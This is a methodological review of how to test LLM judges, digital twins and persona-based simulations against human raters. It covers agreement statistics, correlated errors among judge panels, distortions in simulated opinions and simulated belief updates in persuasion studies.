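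*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) is a version that works when many people each rate only a few items. It repeatedly draws a sample of items with three human labels each, replaces one label per item with the model's, and calculates Krippendorff's alpha with and without the replacement. The model passes if, in at least 95% of the samples, alpha falls by less than a tenth of the human disagreement, which is 1 minus the human alpha. For example, if the human alpha is 0.60, the drop must be less than 0.04.

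With a standard prompt, 18 recent models passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset, or 35%. When each model used its best prompt, they passed in 47%. The dataset mattered more than the model or the prompt. With the standard prompt, every model passed on restaurant reviews and none passed on the Persuasion dataset. Alpha among people on Persuasion was 0.31, and replacing one human label with a model's lowered it to between 0.01 and 0.18. This warning is more relevant to persuasion research than the overall pass rate.

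One image dataset has known correct answers, so Omar and colleagues could check whether the test identifies good judges. Nine combinations of model and prompt were at least as accurate as people, and eight of them passed. None of the 36 less accurate combinations did. These results support using the test for tasks with a correct answer, but they cannot show that it works equally well for judgments of taste.

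### What passing leaves open

Calderon and colleagues prove that, for questions with fixed options, the best possible judge under their test always gives the majority's answer. This is the right target for a study that needs one label per item, but the wrong one for a study of how people's answers differ.

A judge that ignores the items can still pass if one label is common enough. In the summary ratings, 89% of majority scores for factual consistency were 5 out of 5, and Calderon and colleagues note that a judge that always answered 5 would pass. They suggest giving more weight to items with rare labels, so that every label counts equally.

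A model can also pass overall but fail in one group. Omar and colleagues compared models with safety ratings of chatbot conversations from people in 13 overlapping groups, defined by age, education, gender and race. Four models passed when the researchers pooled all the raters, but three of the four failed among Latinx raters when they tested each group separately.

The human annotators may be poor judges. If they and the model make the same mistakes, neither test can detect them. Someone who wanted a model to pass could also recruit careless annotators, which is why Calderon and colleagues ask researchers to report human-human agreement and describe who the annotators were. In simulations by Omar and colleagues, a model that answered at random began to pass when agreement among the humans, measured by alpha, fell below 0.1. They recommend using their test only when this alpha is at least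 0.2.

Nakamura and colleagues object to giving human labels precedence. When careful people disagree about a text, a model that differs from one of them may have chosen another defensible reading. This objection is strong for coding political texts, where the rules are supposed to settle the answer, but weaker for studies of what people prefer, where the researcher wants to know the human answers themselves.

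### Comparing judges and people with the same reference

A judge can also look better than it is because it is tested against an easier target than people are. Researchers often compare a model with the average of several people's scores, but compare people with one another individually. An average is less noisy than a single person's score, so anything that tracks human opinion at all will correlate more strongly with the average.

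*The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the result depends on whether judges are compared with one person or with the average of several. It covers 42 judges, but only one of its two benchmarks kept individual people's scores separate. In that benchmark, three people and five judges, including GPT-4 and DeepSeek-R1, scored 1,182 answers to everyday questions in eight Indian languages. On whether an answer met the requirements of the task, the judges' scores had an average correlation of 0.418 with a single person's scores and 0.519 with the average of all three people's scores. The correlation between two people's scores was 0.474, so the judges appear worse than people on the first comparison and better on the second.

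Their solution is a reference-matched comparison. The researcher holds out one person, averages the scores of the other two, and compares both the judge and the held-out person with that average. The results are given as angles, whose cosines are the correlations. On the requirements of the task, the correlation is about 0.49 for the judges and 0.55 for the held-out person. On whether the language was acceptable, it is 0.25 for the judges and 0.43 for the held-out person.

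Mukherjee and colleagues also recommend reporting three kinds of agreement together, always between individual raters:

| Criterion | Two judges | Two people | Judge and person | Judge–person as a share of person–person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meets the task's requirements | 0.530 | 0.474 | 0.418 | 88% |
| Acceptable language | 0.356 | 0.357 | 0.207 | 58% |
| Free of made-up content | 0.349 | 0.364 | 0.239 | 66% |

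On the last two criteria, which the paper classes as subjective, LLM judges agreed with one another about as much as people did. But their agreement with people was only 58% to 66% of the agreement between people. The judges shared a standard that differed from people's. A researcher who measured only the agreement between judges would have had no reason to suspect this.

The evidence is limited because it comes from only five of the 42 judges, three people per answer and a single criterion with checkable requirements. The gap also varied greatly by language and almost disappeared in Telugu.

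### Why more judges may add little evidence

Averaging the five judges brought their judgments closer to people's. On acceptable language, the correlation with the matched reference rose from about 0.25 for one judge to 0.38 for five, compared with 0.43 for a single held-out person. The gains shrank with each added judge, and Mukherjee and colleagues estimate that the correlation would level off at about 0.40 no matter how many similar judges were added.

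Averaging has a limit because it cancels only the errors that judges don't share. If *n* judges have an average correlation of *r* between their errors, a standard formula gives the number of independent judges that would provide as much information:

*effective number = n ÷ [1 + (n − 1) × r].*

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) reports an average error correlation of 0.206 among ten judges built from five small models. The formula gives 10 ÷ 2.85, so the ten judges are equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise that number above 1 ÷ 0.206, or about 4.9.

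Using models from different companies does not make their errors independent. Hossain and colleagues also tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 pairs of answers. Each was right more than 90% of the time, but their errors correlated at 0.56, so the three were equivalent to an effective number of about 1.4 independent judges. A higher effective number does not guarantee higher accuracy. The majority vote of these three was right on 93.3% of pairs, compared with 91.5% for a mixed panel of eleven with an effective number of 3.8.

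Shared errors can also make a difference look statistically significant when it isn't. If ten judges each vote on 100 pairs of answers and their errors are correlated, the correct analysis treats each pair as one observation, rather than each of the 1,000 votes. On one set of questions, Hossain and colleagues found a significant result in 79% of resampled panels when they counted each vote as an observation, but in only 52% when they counted each pair.

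A unanimous panel of LLM judges can still be wrong. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), nine models from seven families decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer was the majority view of 100 people. The judges were unanimous on 319 of 1,000 items and right on 90.9% of those. If their errors had been independent, they would have been right on more than 99.9%. On all 1,000 items, the panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time and the best single judge 71.8%. On two other datasets, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points.

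Disagreement between models is more informative than agreement. Nakamura and colleagues measured the spread of 13 models' answers on the political tasks with higher human reliability, using a scale from 0 (unanimity) to 0.5 (an even split). The spread averaged 0.075 on texts where the human coders agreed and 0.250 where they did not. A panel of models can therefore help a researcher find the difficult items that people should check, even when its agreement on the remaining items proves little.

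### Ranking systems and judging single items

Many researchers want to know which of two systems, such as two chatbots or two debaters, people prefer overall, so they don't need every verdict to be right. A judge can predict this overall preference well but do poorly on single items, or the reverse.

Suppose people compare systems X and Y on 1,000 questions and prefer X on 600. Judge 1 reverses 30% of the human verdicts at random. Judge 2 reverses only 15%, but always in favour of Y, perhaps because Y writes longer answers:

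| | People | Judge 1 | Judge 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdicts for X | 600 | about 540 | 450 |
| Verdicts for Y | 400 | about 460 | 550 |
| Agreement with people on single items | – | 70% | 85% |
| Overall winner | X | X | Y |

Judge 1's random errors mostly cancel out, and it would pick the right winner more than 99 times in 100. Judge 2 is better on single items but picks the wrong winner. Adding more questions of the same kind would only make that result look more certain.

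*Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (Han and Kim, 2026) compared five LLM judges with 4,000 human votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where users choose between answers from two anonymous chatbots. All five judges had low agreement with the votes on single items, with kappas between 0.05 and 0.30. The paper also compared each judge's ranking of the nine chatbots with the human ranking, using Kendall's tau, which is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in the opposite order. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5 each had a tau of 0.89, which means they ordered 34 of the 36 pairs as the human ranking did. GPT-6 Luna had a tau of 0.17, or 21 matching pairs.

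The kappas are low partly because each item had only one user's vote, and a single user may have unusual taste. The same caution applies to an analysis by the Arena team, cited by Han and Kim, in which the user agreed only 60.6% of the time when twelve judges all chose the same answer. Rankings are less affected because they combine many votes.

Researchers without human data often repeat a comparison with a second judge. Han and Kim tested this on the 23 pairs of chatbots for which people had a clear preference. Haiku and Flash-Lite each named the right winner in 22 pairs and were wrong on the same pair, so repeating the comparison gained nothing. Luna gave a clear result in 14 pairs and was right in 7 of them. Requiring a second judge to agree with Luna removed most of its errors but left a result for only 8 of the 23 pairs. Without human votes, a researcher could not have known which of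 these two cases applied.

How well a judge agrees with people on single answers is a poor guide to how well it agrees with them on rankings of systems, and vice versa. *Re-evaluating Automatic LLM System Ranking for Alignment with Human Preference* (2025) found that the order of the best judges changed substantially depending on which of the two researchers used to score them. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025) points out that even a high correlation between rankings may not show whether a judge can separate a few strong systems with small differences, which is often what practitioners need. Someone comparing two versions of the same debater should therefore check the judge against human votes on debaters that are just as close in skill.

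## Testing whether simulated raters reproduce differences between people

An LLM judge can rank chatbots correctly even if it is often wrong about individual people. But researchers studying opinion or persuasion often want to know how people differ, and several tests show whether simulated raters reproduce those differences.

### Four separate comparisons

Suppose 100 people in each of two towns rate a proposal from 1 (strongly oppose) to 5 (strongly support):

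| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First town | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Second town | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50 | 3 | 2 |

The two towns have the same mean, but people in the first are indifferent and people in the second are sharply divided. A model that always answered 3 would match the second town's mean while wrongly suggesting that its residents were indifferent. Comparing the standard deviations, which measure how far answers typically lie from the mean, would reveal the error.

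A simulation can also match both the mean and the spread and still be wrong. Suppose half of the second town is under 40, and each age group splits evenly between 1 and 5. A model that gave every younger persona a 1 and every older persona a 5 would produce a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 2, along with a four-point age gap that does not exist. Variance, the square of the standard deviation, makes the mistake visible because it divides into two parts:

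*total variance = average variance within groups + variance of the group means.*

The total of 4 lies entirely within the age groups in the real town (4 + 0) and entirely between them in the simulated one (0 + 4).

Even correct age groups don't guarantee correct individuals, since a model could give a 5 to exactly the people who answered 1. A full test therefore needs four comparisons:

| Compare | How | Error it catches |
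|---|---|---|
| Means | Average simulated answer minus average human answer | The simulated population leans too far to one side |
| Spread | Simulated standard deviation divided by the human one, and the share giving each answer | The simulated population agrees with itself too much or too little |
| Subgroup gaps | The difference between two groups' means, first among people and then among personas | The model erases, inflates or reverses a group difference |
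| Individual answers | Correlation, and average distance, between each person's answer and their twin's | The overall picture is right, but the wrong people hold each view |

The last comparison is possible only with digital twins, because a persona that describes a type of person has no single human counterpart.

Some studies also depend on how answers to different questions are related, for example whether people who favour higher taxes also favour stricter gun laws. *Synthetic personas distort the structure of human belief systems* (Barrie and Cerina, 2026) compared 28 models with the 2024 General Social Survey, a long-running survey of Americans, on 52 questions about attitudes. The personas did not reproduce the relationships between answers found in the human data.

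*Should you use LLMs to simulate opinions?* (2025) describes a check that needs no human answers. The researcher asks the model how much each group in a population supports a policy, and what the average support is across the whole population. If the groups' support ranges from 40% to 60%, the average must lie in that range, so a reply of 75% means that at least one of the model's answers is wrong. Passing this check is only a minimum requirement, because invented opinions can also be consistent.

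### Nineteen studies of digital twins

Peng and colleagues invited the people who had supplied the data for Twin-2K-500 to take part in new studies, and 1,784 did. Each person's twin was GPT-4.1 prompted with that person's answers to more than 500 earlier questions, about 128,000 characters of text. People and twins answered the same questions in 19 studies, on subjects such as privacy, political donations, hiring by algorithm and the sharing of misinformation. The researchers preregistered 164 outcomes and compared the means, spread and individual answers of people and twins. They also examined how the twins' accuracy varied between demographic groups, but not whether the twins reproduced the gaps between the groups' answers.

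They used two measures to compare each person's answers with their twin's. Accuracy is 1 minus the average distance between the two answers, as a share of the scale's range. If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, accuracy is 1 − 1/6, or 0.833. Correlation, calculated across people for each outcome, measures whether people who give higher answers have twins who also give higher answers.

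They then ran the same model with less information. One version received only 14 demographic facts, such as age, income and political party, and another received no personal data. They also included random answers.

| Source of the answers | Accuracy | Correlation with people |
|---|---|---|
| Twin with all the personal data | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| Demographic facts only | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| No personal data | 0.734 | 0.080 |
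| Random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 |

The 500 answers raised accuracy by only 0.014 over a model that knew nothing about the person, and by no statistically significant amount over the 14 demographic facts. They improved correlation more. (Correlation is slightly above zero even without personal data because some participants saw different versions of a question.)

Correlation and accuracy can diverge because twins may put people in the right order but at the wrong points on the scale. Peng and colleagues give the example of two demographically similar people who rate their lack of control over their lives at 2 and 4 out of 7. A model given only their demographics might answer 3 for both, missing each rating by one point. Full twins might answer 3 and 5, which also miss by one point each but correctly show which person feels less in control. In the real data for this question, the additional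 information raised the correlation from about 0.11 to 0.56, while accuracy rose only from 0.892 to 0.907.

The twins' averages were also unreliable. Across the 164 outcomes, their mean differed from the human mean by an average of 0.35 standard deviations, and the difference was statistically significant for 105 outcomes. Peng and colleagues calculate that a difference that large is about the error a researcher would expect from surveying ten people.

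Changing the model helped little. The researchers tried GPT-5, DeepSeek, Gemini 3 Pro and a version of GPT-4.1 they had trained on the Twin-2K-500 data. The best correlation from any set-up was 0.232, from GPT-4.1 with its randomness setting at zero. Correlations were higher for questions about cognitive skills, personality and people's dealings with technology, and lower for questions with a socially desirable answer and questions about politics. That is discouraging for persuasion research, which often concerns politics.

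### Five ways the twins differed from people

Peng and colleagues then looked for patterns in the errors and described five distortions. They had not preregistered this part of the analysis, so the distortions are better treated as well-supported hypotheses than as confirmed findings.

The twins were too alike, which the paper calls insufficient individuation. Their answers had a smaller standard deviation than the human answers for 154 of the 164 outcomes. On a scale from 0 to 1, the twins' answers were 0.175 from those of the model without personal data and 0.252 from those of the people they represented. Part of the distance from people is unavoidable, since people's own repeated answers in the original Twin-2K-500 survey differed by about 0.18. But random variation in human answers cannot explain why the twins' answers stayed so close to those of the model without personal data.

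The twins also relied on stereotypes. Full twins gave answers only 0.132 away from those of the demographics-only version. This alone is weak evidence, since the full prompt contained the same demographic facts and the same model produced both sets of answers. The stronger evidence is that the two versions were equally accurate. Adding hundreds of personal answers to the 14 demographic facts brought the twins no closer to the real people, so the twins made little use of those answers.

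The twins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes, moderate political views, or moderate religious attendance. The paper calls this problem of uneven accuracy representation bias.

Some errors had a consistent ideological direction. Compared with their human counterparts' answers, the twins' answers expressed more belief that people are fair and trustworthy, more willingness to pay taxes for other people's healthcare, more acceptance of hiring by algorithm and less concern about targeted advertising. A company that surveyed twins about its own hiring software would therefore underestimate opposition to it.

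The fifth distortion is hyper-rationality. Twins correctly answered factual questions that their human counterparts missed, and chose the textbook answer more often. They also lacked some well-known human biases, though this depended on how famous the experiment was. For example, people tend to keep whichever option is already selected for them (the default effect). The twins showed a strong default effect in a classic experiment but none in a new one, most likely because the model's training data described the classic experiment. A researcher who validates twins on famous studies may therefore be measuring the model's recall of those studies.

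### Why other studies report 85% and 88%

Results from two earlier studies looked much more favourable. Park and colleagues built twins of more than 1,000 people from two-hour interviews and reported 85% relative accuracy on the General Social Survey. Toubia and colleagues reported 88% for the original Twin-2K-500 twins. Neither figure is the percentage of questions the twins answered correctly.

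Both are ratios of the twin's accuracy to the accuracy with which people reproduced their own answers when they took the survey again. For Toubia and colleagues, the calculation was roughly 72% ÷ 82% = 88%. Dividing this way is reasonable, because no twin should have to predict a person better than the person's own earlier answers do. But it produces a high number from fairly ordinary predictions, and it doesn't compare the twin with a model that knows nothing about the person.

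Almost all of a high score can come from the scale and the base model, as applying the same calculation to the 19 new studies shows. These studies have no repeat survey of their own, so we have to assume that the 82% applies to them too. On that assumption, the full twins would score 0.748 ÷ 0.82, or 91%, while the model without personal data would score 90% and random answers would score 77%.

The accuracy measure also rewards cautious answers near the middle of the scale, even though these remove differences between people. If people are spread evenly over a five-point scale, a program that always answers 3 is off by 1.2 points on average, for an accuracy of 0.70, while random answers would score 0.60.

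Park and colleagues also reported much higher correlations than Peng and colleagues, but they calculated each correlation across questions for one person, whereas Peng and colleagues calculated each one across people for one question. Suppose one person answers three questions 5, 3 and 1, and another answers them 4, 3 and 2. A model that predicts 5, 3 and 1 for everybody can't distinguish between the two people, yet its predictions correlate perfectly with each person's answers across questions, because both people's answers fall in equal steps from the first question to the third.

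The earlier results may partly reflect better twins. An interview might contain more useful information than a questionnaire, and Peng and colleagues did not test interviews. However, they point out that the interview data are not public, so outsiders cannot check how much the interviews overlapped with the survey questions. A fair comparison would ask both kinds of twin the same new questions and report the correlation across people, alongside the result for a model with no personal data. Even a correlation of 0.20 is somewhat useful for researchers who combine twins with human answers, but it is far too low for twins to replace individuals.

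### Exaggerated and flattened differences

In September 2026 the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, published a comparison of digital twins with high-quality opinion polls. *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith and colleagues, 2026) concludes that the twins estimated public opinion poorly, with especially large errors for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults. According to *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith and colleagues, 2026), another part of the same study, the twins tended to exaggerate differences between demographic groups and made some answers look almost universal when people were more divided.

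Exaggerated gaps and near-unanimity may seem like opposite errors, but one habit can produce both. Suppose a model gives every persona the answer that is most likely for that persona's group. Here are two invented questions, with groups of equal size:

| | Group 1 agrees | Group 2 agrees | Gap | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First question: people | 70% | 40% | 30 points | 55% |
| First question: likeliest answer every time | 100% | 0% | 100 points | 50% |
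| Second question: people | 70% | 55% | 15 points | 62.5% |
| Second question: likeliest answer every time | 100% | 100% | 0 points | 100% |

When the groups have different majorities, the model exaggerates the gap between them. When they have the same majority, it erases the gap and makes everyone appear to agree. In both cases it removes the disagreement within each group. On the first question it gets the overall figure nearly right, because an error of 30 points in one direction largely offsets an error of 40 points in the other.

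A model can also flatten group differences by keeping every answer close to its default. If each group's answer to the first question moved halfway towards a default of 50%, the groups would be at 60% and 45%, and the gap would shrink from 30 points to 15. Peng and colleagues' twins stayed close to their default answers, and so did Maier and colleagues' simulated shoppers, who nearly always answered 3 when asked for a number. No experiment has isolated either explanation, but together they suggest looking for exaggeration where the persona names a trait that the model strongly associates with one side, and for flattening where the model has a strong default or the persona gives it little information.

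In *When LLMs Speak for Groups* (Ratto, 2026), three leading models understated differences between groups on some topics and exaggerated them on others. The models answered questions from ten surveys in the US and Canada, on subjects including health, crime, education and values, using personas that specified characteristics such as sex, age, education, race and income. They rarely identified which groups differed most. On some questions they erased real differences in access to services and other everyday experiences, while exaggerating differences by education, sex and race. Two models sometimes misrepresented the same group on the same question in different ways, so a researcher can't apply a single correction to all models.

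Ratto also found that the models' answers for each group were less accurate than the survey's average answer applied to every group. This simple method had an advantage because it used the true average from human data, which the models had to estimate. The result means that someone who already has a reliable national average should not expect a model to break it down accurately by group. It does not prove that the group information in the personas made the models worse.

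The groups with the largest errors overlap across studies. Ratto found lower accuracy for people with less education, lower incomes or no work, and for racial and ethnic minorities. This agrees with the education and income results for the digital twins, and with Pew's finding about Black adults. A small error for the whole population therefore does not guarantee a small error for any particular group.

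Verasight's *Synthetic Sampling Report IV* reports that, in the company's first test, simulated samples came within four percentage points of the population figures on common political questions. Errors for subgroups averaged 10 points and reached 30 for the smallest ones. Human samples of small subgroups are also unreliable. With 30 people, the standard error from chance is about 9 points on an evenly divided question. The 30-point figure therefore probably overstates the model's error, but the 10-point average is harder to attribute to chance.

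Verasight has an interest in this result because it sells surveys of real people, but it later tried to build the strongest simulation it could. Verasight's *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* reports that this simulation recovered the overall pattern of partisan opinion on a few prominent political questions. It still failed on most other questions and for subgroups.

### Repeated surveys

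Researchers sometimes defend a simulated sample by running it again and getting the same result. Jahn, Klinke, Guhl and Murr tested that defence with a survey about plant-based meat alternatives, repeated in three weekly waves. *Consistently Wrong* (CRC TRR 190 Coffee Break, 2026), a summary from their research centre, describes three samples of real people and 21 datasets simulated with ChatGPT, Qwen and Gemini, with 123 variables in all.

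Stability depended heavily on how the researchers generated the simulated people. When they asked for a batch in a single prompt, the datasets passed 59% of the consistency checks on average. Generating respondents one after another raised this to 75%. A two-stage method, in which the model first created a varied set of personas and then expanded it into a larger sample, raised it to 86%, compared with 87% for the human samples.

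Agreement with people hardly improved, and its average score stayed below 0.50 in nearly all the simulated conditions, including the most stable ones. Broad preferences and demographics were fairly stable, but perceptions of products and relationships between variables were much less stable. The survey covers one subject, so the exact figures may not apply elsewhere. Still, a simulated sample can be almost as repeatable as a human one yet describe a different population. Tiwari's small judges showed a similar pattern, giving nearly identical scores on every run while agreeing poorly with people.

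### Which people provide the comparison

All these tests need human answers as a reference, and the choice of people affects the result. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) examined MultiPref, a dataset in which two crowd workers and two screened experts compared each of 10,461 pairs of chatbot answers. The two experts disagreed on 50.1% of pairs. To avoid settling disagreements within either group, Jha focused on the 2,885 pairs for which the two crowd workers agreed with each other and so did the two experts. Even there, the experts' verdict differed from the crowd's on 23.6% of pairs, counting a tie as a verdict, and the two groups named opposite winners on 9.2%.

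Some of these reversals would happen even if experts and crowd workers had the same tastes. When a population is evenly divided between answers A and B, two people drawn from it will sometimes agree on A while the next two agree on B. The figures therefore reflect both differences between the groups and differences between individuals.

The six chatbots ranked in the same order whichever group supplied the verdicts. Changing the group shifted a chatbot's win rate by about two percentage points, and most of the six were further apart than that. But when Jha repeatedly resampled the pairs, at least one chatbot changed places in 28% of the samples. Jha estimates that the chance would be 86% for ten chatbots over the same range of win rates, and almost 100% for twenty.

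The three LLM judges agreed with the crowd more often than with the experts. On pairs where reversing the order of the answers did not change a judge's verdict, the judges agreed with the crowd's majority 47% to 54% of the time and with the experts' majority 43% to 47%. The gap was four to seven percentage points for each judge. When Jha included every pair, the gap was smaller, and for two of the three judges it could have been due to chance. Szymanski and colleagues found a much larger gap in the same direction on health advice, where GPT-4's judgments were closer to those of laypeople than to those of professionals. Researchers who report that a judge matches "human preferences" should therefore state whose preferences they were, and keep each rater's answers so that others can check.

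### Predicting where people will disagree

A model might fail to identify who holds which opinion but still predict which questions divide people. If so, researchers could spend their budget for human participants on those questions.

*LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (Inoshita, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 2,000 Reddit comments. Three to five people had labelled the emotion in each comment, choosing from 27 emotions and "neutral". Four models, including GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, labelled every comment 40 times at several temperatures, the setting that controls how random a model's output is. The researchers calculated the entropy, a measure of variability, of the human labels and of each model's labels for every comment.

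If a model predicts disagreement well, comments with high human entropy should have high model entropy. The rank correlations between the two were only 0.20 to 0.24. With so few people per comment, the human entropies are rough estimates, so even a perfect model could not have reached 1. But RoBERTa, a much smaller and older model trained on labelled comments from the same collection, reached 0.47. Part of that advantage may come from overlap with its training data, since the researchers drew their 2,000 comments from the full collection.

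Making GPT-5.4-mini's answers more random by raising the temperature from 0 to 1 brought its labels slightly closer to the human distribution overall, but its entropy correlation stayed at about 0.21. The added variety was not concentrated on the comments that divided people. The models did best with emotions that people express in obvious words, such as gratitude and love, and worst with those that depend on context, such as approval and realization.

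Inoshita and colleagues also tried to correct the models' distributions using human labels for other comments. Their best method learned, for each emotion, how the model's rate of using the label corresponded to the human rate. It reduced the gap between the human and model distributions by 12% to 14% for three of the models and slightly increased it for the fourth. The corrected models' gaps were still far larger than RoBERTa's.

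Nakamura and colleagues had more success with political texts. The 13 different models they used disagreed much more often on the texts that divided human coders. The tasks are too different for a direct comparison, but disagreement among different models may be a better guide to human disagreement than variation in one model's repeated answers.

### Whether richer personal data helps

These results may reflect how much a persona leaves out. Age, income and party are weak predictors of how someone will judge a particular text, and even 500 survey answers may not cover what affects that judgment. Examples of the person's own judgments on similar material might work better.

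*PERSONAJUDGE* (He, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a language model could predict the individual judgments of 32 trained annotators. The annotators compared pairs of chatbot answers for helpfulness, harmlessness or both, and could choose either answer or "neutral". Each made 100 judgments per task, then watched a replay of their work and explained their decisions aloud. The researchers asked the model to predict each person's judgments on 60 other pairs after showing it up to eight of that person's earlier judgments, with or without the explanations and a record of clicks and reading times.

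Personal data helped most when Claude 3.5 Sonnet was given eight examples and the spoken explanations. Its accuracy in predicting a person's harmlessness judgments rose by 9.9 percentage points, from 48.2% without personal data to 58.1%. For helpfulness, the same set-up raised accuracy from 50.0% to 55.8%. Averaged over all 64 combinations of model, data and number of examples, the gains were only 2.8 points for harmlessness and 1.4 for helpfulness. The 9.9-point gain was barely significant (p = 0.046), which is weak evidence for a result picked from so many combinations.

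There is better evidence that the examples supplied some information about the individual. When the researchers replaced a person's examples with another annotator's, average accuracy fell by 2.8 points for harmlessness and 4.4 for helpfulness. Explanations helped most, while records of clicks and reading times often reduced accuracy. Four examples worked almost as well as eight. These results support a limited version of the reply, that a few of a person's judgments, given with reasons and on the same kind of task, can give a model some information about that person.

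But the method did not reliably beat a rule that always predicted each person's most common answer, such as "neutral" for someone who chose "neutral" most often. This is a stricter comparison than a model with no personal data, and any study of personalised judges should include it.

The cases in which a person disagreed with the majority, about a fifth of the total, are the most revealing. He and colleagues emphasise that the model matched the person's answer in 37% of these cases for harmlessness and 36% for helpfulness, whereas predicting the majority's answer would always fail. However, random guessing among three options would succeed 33% of the time. The model was also less accurate overall for people who disagreed with the majority more often, with a correlation between disagreement and accuracy of −0.46 for harmlessness and −0.68 for helpfulness.

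The four models in this study date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may make better use of the same examples. But the four models were worst at imitating the people who matter most in a study of differences. A model that does well only for typical people adds little beyond the average response. Researchers can check whether a model does better than that by separately scoring the cases where people disagree.

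## Testing whether a model can simulate a change of belief

A simulated rater can get a belief update wrong by starting from the wrong prior belief or by reacting to the argument differently than a person would. In a study of Reddit comments, Pohl and colleagues tested both possibilities by pairing every human update with a simulated one.

### One simulated update for every human one

Each of the 391 UK participants went through the same steps:

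1. They read a statement about a universal basic income, penalty shootouts in football or weight-loss drugs such as Ozempic. Half of them, chosen at random, saw the statement in reverse, for example "There should be no Universal Basic Income." They rated their agreement from −2 to 2 and said how familiar they were with the topic.

2. They read three comments from ChangeMyView. For each topic the researchers had prepared one set that leaned in favour, one that leaned against and one that was more neutral, and each person received a set at random.

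3. They rated the statement again and ranked the three comments by how convincing they were.

4. After doing this for all three topics, they answered questions about their background and took a ten-question personality test.

This produced 1,173 pairs of before and after ratings. Six models then simulated each person's response. The prompt contained the person's background and personality scores, their familiarity with the topic, their actual first rating, and the statement and comments they had seen. Each model returned a final rating, a ranking of the comments and a reason written in the person's voice.

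Nobody rated a statement twice without reading comments in between, so the study cannot show how much of each update the comments caused.

### Small average errors and large individual ones

The main result is the mean difference, which is the model's final rating minus the person's, averaged over all pairs. Opposite errors cancel, so a model that gave everyone in a sharply divided town the middle answer could still have a mean difference near zero.

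The design makes such cancellation likely. If a model overreacted to the comments, it would finish too high after a favourable set and too low after an unfavourable one, but its average error over both sets could still be close to zero. The mean difference is therefore a poor check on whether a model reacts to arguments by the right amount, which is what persuasion researchers most want to know.

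The published p-values allow a rough estimate of the individual errors. To calculate a p-value, Pohl and colleagues repeatedly swapped the human and simulated ratings within randomly chosen pairs and recorded how much the average moved. It moves more when the individual errors are large. If the test treated all 1,173 pairs separately, then

*typical error = size of the mean difference × √1,173 ÷ z,*

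where *z* is the number of standard errors that corresponds to the p-value. For GPT-5.2, a p-value of 0.017 corresponds to a *z* of 2.39, so the typical error is 0.0725 × 34.2 ÷ 2.39, or about 1.04 points. (This is a root-mean-square error, which gives extra weight to large misses.)

| Model | Mean difference | p-value | Typical error, estimated from the p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.119 | below 0.001 | – |
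| GPT-5.2 | 0.073 | 0.017 | 1.04 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −0.058 | 0.058 | 1.05 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.055 | 0.082 | 1.09 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | −0.021 | 0.520 | 1.09 |
| GPT-5-Mini | 0.011 | 0.752 | 1.20 |

GPT-5-Mini looks best on the mean difference, but it has the largest typical error of the five models for which that error can be estimated. A typical error of more than one point is considerable on a scale from −2 to 2.

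Pohl and colleagues tested six models, so they required a p-value below 0.0083, and only Llama's difference met that threshold. They describe the updates of four other models as faithful to the human data and see promise in using models as proxies for participants.

That conclusion is stronger than the test supports, since failing to find a difference is not evidence that there is none. The same calculation gives a 95% confidence interval of about −0.12 to 0.00 for Claude, so its true bias could be as large as the one observed for Llama. For GPT-5-Mini, the interval is about −0.06 to 0.08. These results rule out a large bias in one direction, but to claim equivalence, a researcher needs to set an acceptable margin in advance and test against it. The margin would have to be small here, because people's average stance hardly moved either.

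### The rule that predicts no change

A model given a person's first rating already has much of the information it needs to predict the second, so the right baseline is a rule that ignores the comments and predicts that everyone will repeat their first answer. Since the average human rating changed little, this rule would probably also have a mean difference near zero, and it might well pass the test that five of the models passed.

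Pohl and colleagues do not report how well the rule performs. Its error for each person is simply the size of that person's change, so

*(typical error of the rule)² = (standard deviation of the changes' size)² + (average size of the changes)².*

The standard deviation was 0.87, but the paper shows the average only in a chart. If people moved by less than about 0.57 points on average, the rule would beat all five models that have an estimate in the table. It would lose to all five only if the average were above about 0.83 points. Pohl and colleagues have released their data, so anyone can calculate the exact average. Without it, the study does not establish that the models added anything to the first rating they were given.

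In their ChangeMyView study, Chen and colleagues collected 3,016 pairs of replies. Both replies in a pair answered the same post, but only one had changed the poster's mind, so the same baseline of always predicting no change would be right exactly 50% of the time. Eight models played the poster and predicted whether each reply would change the poster's mind. All of them beat the baseline. The best, GPT-5.5, was right about 59% of the time (a kappa of 0.178), and the worst, GPT-4o-mini, had a kappa of 0.079.

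Chen and colleagues selected the replies so that half had changed the poster's mind. If only one reply in ten did so, always predicting no change would be right 90% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite accepted 84% of the successful replies and 75% of the unsuccessful ones, so it would be right only 31% of the time. GLM-4.7, which rejected replies much more often, would be right about 70% of the time. A researcher who uses a model to estimate how often arguments succeed should therefore test it on a sample with a realistic success rate.

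### When the model has to guess the prior belief

Pohl and colleagues also withheld the first rating and had the models guess it from the person's background, personality and familiarity with the topic. All six models' guesses were distributed significantly differently from the human ratings, with too few guesses of strong agreement or strong disagreement.

The models then updated from their own guesses of the first ratings. This time the mean difference between simulated and human final ratings was significant for every model, with p-values below 0.0001. The models' performance in the original test had evidently depended heavily on having the real first ratings.

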